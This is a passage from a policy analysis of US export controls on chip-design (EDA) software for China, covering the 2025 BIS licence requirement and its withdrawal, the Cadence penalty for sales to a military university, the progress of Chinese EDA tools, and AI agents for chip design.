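On 2 July BIS told Cadence and Synopsys that it had rescinded their licence requirements with immediate effect. Siemens confirmed that it had received a similar notice. Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese commerce ministry about the return of EDA software, ethane and aircraft engines. The spokesperson described the American withdrawal and China's review of export licences as steps to carry out the London framework (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way*, 2025). The two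 governments' accounts therefore agree closely on what they exchanged, though neither published the full terms.

### Security measure or bargaining counter

The military justification had some basis in fact. Phytium had used American design software for a military customer's computers, and BIS had already warned Cadence about a suspected front for a military university. Software used to design phone processors can also help design processors for a weapons laboratory, and a supplier in California cannot easily see what happens to the software after delivery.

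But on the same day that BIS wrote to Cadence, it gave nearly the same justification to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company that exports ethane and butane. The military link is much harder to see for ethane, which is used to make plastics, than for chip design tools. BIS soon dropped the butane requirement. In late June the Commerce Department let companies ship ethane to China but not unload it there without authorisation. Holding the cargo offshore makes sense if the government expects to release it once China meets its side of a deal, but it does little to address concerns about how Chinese factories would use the gas.

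The way BIS ended the software restriction supports the same conclusion. BIS announced no new customer screening or other safeguard to replace the requirement. In its withdrawal letter to Enterprise, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025), it merely reminded the company that the existing export rules still applied. Those rules were already in force in May, when BIS judged the risk of diversion unacceptable. Nothing either government announced in the following 40 days had reduced the Chinese military's ability to obtain the software.

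An official might still have believed in the risk but decided that a shortage of magnets for American car factories was worse. The Commerce Department had also said its restrictions accompanied a review, so it was not committed to keeping them. However, it published no findings explaining why the software had become safe to sell, and Lutnick publicly tied the withdrawal to rare earths. Hassett's remarks suggest that the administration had separated the controls it would trade, which turned out to include the EDA requirement, from those it would keep.

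The evidence that BIS sent the letters for that purpose in May is much weaker than the evidence for how officials used the requirement in June. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) called the ban a response to delayed rare-earth approvals and said it looked like a negotiating tactic, partly because a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but officials may have had several motives.

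Using the licence requirement as a bargaining chip created problems for later controls. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told the Associated Press that China had been complaining about US export controls for nearly 20 years, and that negotiating on them would be unprecedented. She argued that doing so had given China an opening to raise them in future talks. Chinese companies now have reason to think that a sudden restriction on design software might be temporary, but also to fear another one. Cadence warned investors in July that affected customers might already have found replacements for its products.

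### The position since July 2025

Statements from Cadence and Siemens contradict some trade reports that the July withdrawal covered only software for older process nodes. Cadence wrote that BIS had rescinded the requirements in the May letter, and mentioned no exception. Siemens told Export Compliance Daily that it had restored full access to 3D991 and 3E991 items and resumed sales and support in China. The older restrictions, including 3D006 and the Entity List, remained in place, which may have caused the confusion.

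Trump threatened a new software restriction three months later, after China had announced much broader controls on rare earths. On 10 October 2025, he said on social media that the United States would impose export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He did not define the term, but EDA was an obvious candidate. He and Xi reached another truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year, and the American software controls did not take effect on 1 November.

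As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to have published no rule bringing back the broad EDA requirement. Its chip rule of 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and extends licence requirements for such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The phrase "Advanced IC Design" in the title of Morrison Foerster's summary refers to the checks that foundries make on chip designers, not to a new control on the designers' software.

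A licence requirement could be in force even though no rule has been published, because the May 2025 requirement was never a published rule either. The public learned of it from press reports and company filings. Synopsys and Cadence, as listed companies, would probably have to tell investors about another letter covering all of China, but they might not have to disclose one about a single customer.

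## Enforcement, continued use and Chinese alternatives

A licence requirement slows a Chinese chip designer only if the company cannot get design software another way. It might buy American software under another name, keep using copies it already has, or switch to a Chinese supplier.

### Cadence's sales to a military university

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) answers to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for building the TianHe supercomputers with American processors. BIS believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university through an account under the name Central South CAD Center. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans to that account, worth about $45.3 million, between September 2015 and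 September 2020.

The subsidiary's staff had several reasons to be suspicious of CSCC. Its street address did not exist, but closely resembled one on the university's campus. Three months after the listing, an employee warned colleagues by email to be careful what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2016 the subsidiary's letters inviting CSCC engineers to a training event in Israel stated that the university would pay their expenses. One technician who visited the site described a "military based campus", and another reported that the site had no internet access.

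Some of this reached senior managers. In August 2016 Cadence's vice president for Asia Pacific wrote to a colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer. The subsidiary then sold CSCC more than $43 million of products, and he approved two of the transactions. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC itself for an assurance about military use. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance executive suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and $15.6 million of exports followed. Cadence was checking whether CSCC would pay, and missed what the lack of public information suggested about who CSCC was.

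Cadence's American lawyers stopped the sales in September 2020, after a change in the rules on military customers prompted a closer review. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, the chip designer that McCaul and Cotton wrote about, although one employee called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer". Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, but the EAR also forbid companies to transfer items they have reason to know were exported illegally. Cadence moved software and design IP to Phytium between November 2020 and February 2021. It never completed the hardware transfers and froze Phytium's account eight days before BIS added Phytium to the list.

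On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after withdrawing the broad software restriction, BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million on Cadence. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case, with forfeitures that BIS (2025) put at $45 million. BIS will credit half of its penalty once Cadence pays the criminal fine, which brings the net total to just over $140 million. That is about three times the value of the sales and a quarter of what Cadence sold in China in 2024. A penalty this large gives suppliers good reason to check their customers, though it came almost five years after the last sale.

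The case may also have been easier to discover than most because it mainly involved hardware, which needs people to install and repair it. A front company that only downloads programs would leave fewer traces. Hardware, sold or lent with some related software, made up about $32 million of the total, while software sold on its own made up only $2.6 million.

Buying through a reseller hides the customer further. CSIS reports that a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence company, bought American design software through distributors in Hong Kong, and that the weapons maker Norinco used intermediaries in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands. These examples show that companies can evade the Entity List, but CSIS doesn't estimate how common such purchases are.

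### Copies already in China

Cadence had procedures for cutting off customers that BIS later listed, but gaps in its systems let Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron keep downloading software at various times between September 2016 and December 2021. According to BIS, they did not receive the licence keys for most of what they downloaded. The keys therefore limited the damage when the block on downloads failed. The three companies may have been able to use the rest of the software, but BIS does not say how much there was or which products it included.

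Huawei also had licences that it had bought lawfully. CSIS reports that Huawei and its chip design arm, HiSilicon, had acquired many ten-year licences for tools that support designs down to 7 nm. If Huawei bought the last of them shortly before BIS listed it in May 2019, those would expire around 2029. Until then, it can run the software without updates or support, which is a modest handicap on a process that the software already handles. The most advanced process available to Huawei in China has been SMIC's 7 nm line, so the old tools may suit the manufacturing available to it fairly well.

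Customers without valid keys may turn to unlicensed copies. An anti-piracy committee of the EDA industry's trade body has estimated that 30 to 40% of EDA use relies on pirated licences. CSIS repeats the estimate without a date. The figure is global, and an industry group has some interest in a high number, so it would be wrong to apply it to Chinese designers of advanced chips.

Piracy is likely to be less common at the leading edge because foundries frequently revise the process design kits (PDKs) for advanced processes, and an outdated tool or kit produces errors that may alert the foundry. CSIS concludes that large-scale use of pirated tools is impractical below 28 nm, though it doesn't rule this out for well-resourced Chinese companies. The argument is strongest for designs sent to TSMC, because a Chinese foundry that wants the order has much less reason to object to how its customer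 got the software.

### What Chinese tools can do

In 2022, Kleinhans expected that Chinese companies would not offer a full set of design tools for cutting-edge chips this decade, but found that some narrower alternatives already existed. S2C sold prototyping hardware, which lets engineers try out a design before manufacture, and Kleinhans considered it competitive worldwide. Primarius earned half of its 2021 revenue outside China.

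By October 2025 Chinese tools covered more of the chip design process, but not all of it. According to a 2023 Chinese industry report cited by CSIS, domestic products existed in about 70% of EDA categories but did not yet form a complete tool chain. Empyrean claimed to support designs down to 7 nm, and Huawei claimed to have software for 14 nm and above. A claim to support 7 nm can mean that one tool in the design flow works at that node, but designing a 7 nm processor without American software requires far more than that.

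Empyrean has since been buying companies to fill the gaps. In November 2026 it planned to pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for control of Easy-Logic, a specialist in optimising digital logic (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*). Its latest deals also cover verification and place-and-route (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). These are central steps in the RTL-to-GDSII flow, so the purchases suggest that China's largest supplier still had serious weaknesses in digital design. Chinese companies find it harder to buy foreign competitors. In August 2022 the British government blocked Hejian, a Chinese startup, from acquiring the EDA company Pulsic.

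Huawei is trying to connect the separate Chinese tools. On 24 November 2026 it presented a working toolchain that it had tested on an actual chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Phlexing, a Hangzhou company that spent several years developing tools with Huawei, supplied two of the programs. One calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, which engineers need for the timing check, and the other tests whether the power supply is reliable. Phlexing's chairman called the toolchain the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools.

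That is the most important evidence so far against Kleinhans's forecast, because the 2023 industry report found no connected chain. But it does not refute the forecast. The chairman was promoting his own product, and the account doesn't specify the manufacturing process, the type of chip, or whether the team used American tools for any step. A chain that can produce only a simple 28 nm controller would be useful to Chinese industry but would not replace Synopsys for designing an AI processor.

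Huawei may also change what the tools have to do. In May 2026 it proposed stacking circuits vertically to shorten the time signals take to travel, and it aims to match the density of 1.4 nm chips by 2031 without the most advanced lithography machines. Within days Peking University researchers presented a prototype design tool for such chips, and Empyrean later released Argus, which checks the layouts of stacked chips (both described in Cao's *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, 2026). *Huawei's Tau Law exposes China's EDA gap* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Empyrean was also extending its tools for memory chips. If Huawei and Chinese factories develop the stacking method, Chinese tool suppliers could have an advantage because they would probably see the process data first. But the analysts in Cao's article still expected progress to be difficult,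 and a prototype needs much more development before a company would trust it with an expensive set of masks.

### What Chinese customers buy

Sales figures are a rougher measure of how far customers have switched. The table lists the Chinese and world markets separately. Its figures come from CSIS, except the last, which is from Kundojjala and colleagues.

| Market | Year | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | All Chinese suppliers |
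|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | – | 6.24% |
| China | 2020 | – | 11.5% |
| China | 2021 | 90% | – |
| China | 2022 | – | 12.5% |
| China | 2023 | About 80% | – |
| World | 2022 | – | 2% |
| World | 2026 | More than 85% | – |

The estimates are not fully consistent. In 2020 and 2021, the two groups' shares of the Chinese market add up to more than 100%, and CSIS puts the three big suppliers' current share at both about 70% and more than 80% without explaining the difference. Chinese suppliers have clearly gained market share since 2018, but it isn't clear how quickly they have gained it since 2022. Empyrean, the largest of them, had 6% of the Chinese market in 2024. The shares probably understate how much Chinese engineers rely on American tools, because unlicensed copies produce no revenue.

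American companies' sales in China rose at least at first, even as Chinese companies gained market share, because the whole market was growing quickly. Kleinhans found that the quarterly revenue of both Synopsys and Cadence in China tripled between early 2017 and early 2022.

It is harder to establish whether the 40-day restriction in 2025 changed what Chinese customers bought. The Wire China reported that the restriction had benefited Chinese developers. But world sales of design software and IP rose by 8.6% in the second quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.1 Billion in Revenue* (2025). In the third quarter they rose by 8.8%, with double-digit growth in the Asia-Pacific region (SEMI (2026)). World sales therefore did not collapse, but these totals could easily hide a shift in China alone. Suppliers also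 sell multi-year contracts, so a customer who decided in June 2025 to leave Cadence might still be paying it today.

BIS tried to slow a Chinese supplier directly by adding Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024. The listing does not stop Chinese chip companies from buying Empyrean's software. CSIS reports that the company lost access to important American technology and transferred control to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group. Since then Empyrean has released new products and bought competitors, so the listing has evidently not crippled it. The listing could do more harm if foundries outside China stopped sharing process data with the company. In 2022 Empyrean belonged to partner programmes at Samsung and TSMC, but there appears to be no public evidence of what happened to those partnerships after the listing.

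### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Critics argue that export controls on design software weaken American suppliers and create customers for their Chinese competitors. Douglas Fuller, a researcher on China's chip industry, put the objection in the title of a 2020 paper, *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*. The same year Cadence, which had a clear interest in the findings, commissioned the consultancy Compass Lexecon to study stricter unilateral controls on EDA. Kleinhans, citing that study, writes that the Chinese supplier Empyrean hoped to extend its full flow from analog chips to cutting-edge logic by 2030. This supports both sides, because Chinese designers could not have switched quickly but had a domestic supplier that planned to expand its tools.

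CSIS makes the fullest recent case that controls push China to replace American tools. Its funders included SEMI's ESD Alliance, the trade body for the EDA industry, and the chipmaking equipment manufacturers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation. All three have an interest in fewer restrictions on sales to China. Even so, the report's conclusion is more moderate than its argument. In chip design, CSIS considers shortages of engineers and weak enforcement bigger threats to American economic security than Chinese substitution.

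Rough figures suggest that a permanent ban would help Chinese suppliers a good deal more than it would hurt the American ones, for whom China is about an eighth to a sixth of sales. Synopsys and Cadence sold about $1.5 billion in China in their 2024 financial years. Kleinhans puts the industry's research spending at 35% of revenue, so if the two companies lost all their Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, they would spend over $500 million a year less on it. CSIS estimates that all Chinese EDA companies together spend only $270 million on research. It values the Chinese market at $1.69 billion in 2023, so a 12.5% share would bring Chinese suppliers about $200 million. If they picked up a fifth of the lost American sales, their revenue at home would more than double. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different years.

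Long (2025) estimated in *Decoupling Risks* that American companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year of a complete break with China, but this estimate is less useful here because the model covers semiconductor sales in general.

Defenders of controls reply that China was going to replace foreign suppliers anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which covers manufacturing equipment, notes that China's localisation policy predates the controls and that China made the most progress in sectors without them. Design software partly fits this pattern. China's main state chip fund invested in Empyrean in 2018, a year before Huawei's listing, and the government had supported the industry since the 1990s. But Kleinhans found that many Chinese EDA startups dated from after 2018, when the rivalry with the United States intensified. State money may have come first, but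 the fear of losing American software gave customers a reason to try Chinese tools.

The leading EDA companies' remaining advantages are their research budgets and their access to foundries. The global industry spends about $4.6 billion a year on research, 17 times as much as the Chinese companies, and employs 43,000 specialists, compared with China's 4,500. Kleinhans expected the October 2022 equipment controls to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nm, forcing Chinese EDA companies to get data on newer processes from TSMC or Samsung. That part of his argument has weakened because SMIC makes 7 nm chips for Huawei, so Chinese EDA companies can now learn an advanced process at home. They still depend largely on foreign foundries for anything newer.

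Kleinhans, whose paper the US State Department funded, proposed that Washington control software for cutting-edge chips while paying for open-source tools for older processes. Cheaper tools would help universities, startups and makers of medical or industrial devices, which design too few chips to justify the price of a commercial licence. Chinese companies, including those that sell EDA software, could use the same code, but Kleinhans argued that open-source tools would not threaten the American lead at the cutting edge. That still seems right, since *Open EDA Tools general version* (Martínez-Rodríguez, Pustakhod and colleagues, 2026), an EU-funded survey, found major gaps between open-source and commercial tools. The proposal would give up some leverage over simple chips, where China already has alternatives.

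### AI that runs the design tools

Suppliers are now building AI models that can operate their software. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop a model called GPT-Synopsys. Engineers will be able to give it a goal, such as lower power use, and AI agents will run the design tools, interpret the results, change the design and try again. OpenAI receives a licence to use Synopsys's tools and the companies share the revenue, according to *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026).

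Synopsys wants to offer something similar in China. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build tools for that market (IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) summarises the interview). Such a product would make Chinese designers faster, which is what the export controls are meant to prevent. It would also keep them dependent on Synopsys, because the AI would still need Synopsys's programs to do the calculations.

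Chinese suppliers are doing the same with their own tools. Empyrean says that AI agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). That speedup would not make the tool's predictions more accurate.

There is little direct evidence yet that AI makes competing EDA tools easier to build, although investors have worried that it could replace EDA software altogether. AI could plausibly help competitors, because agents can write and test code, which would reduce the advantage of having ten times as many engineers. They could also make switching tools easier, because the agent, rather than a whole design team, would have to learn the new program. AI would help much less with getting access to a foundry's confidential process data or persuading the foundry to accept a new tool's results.
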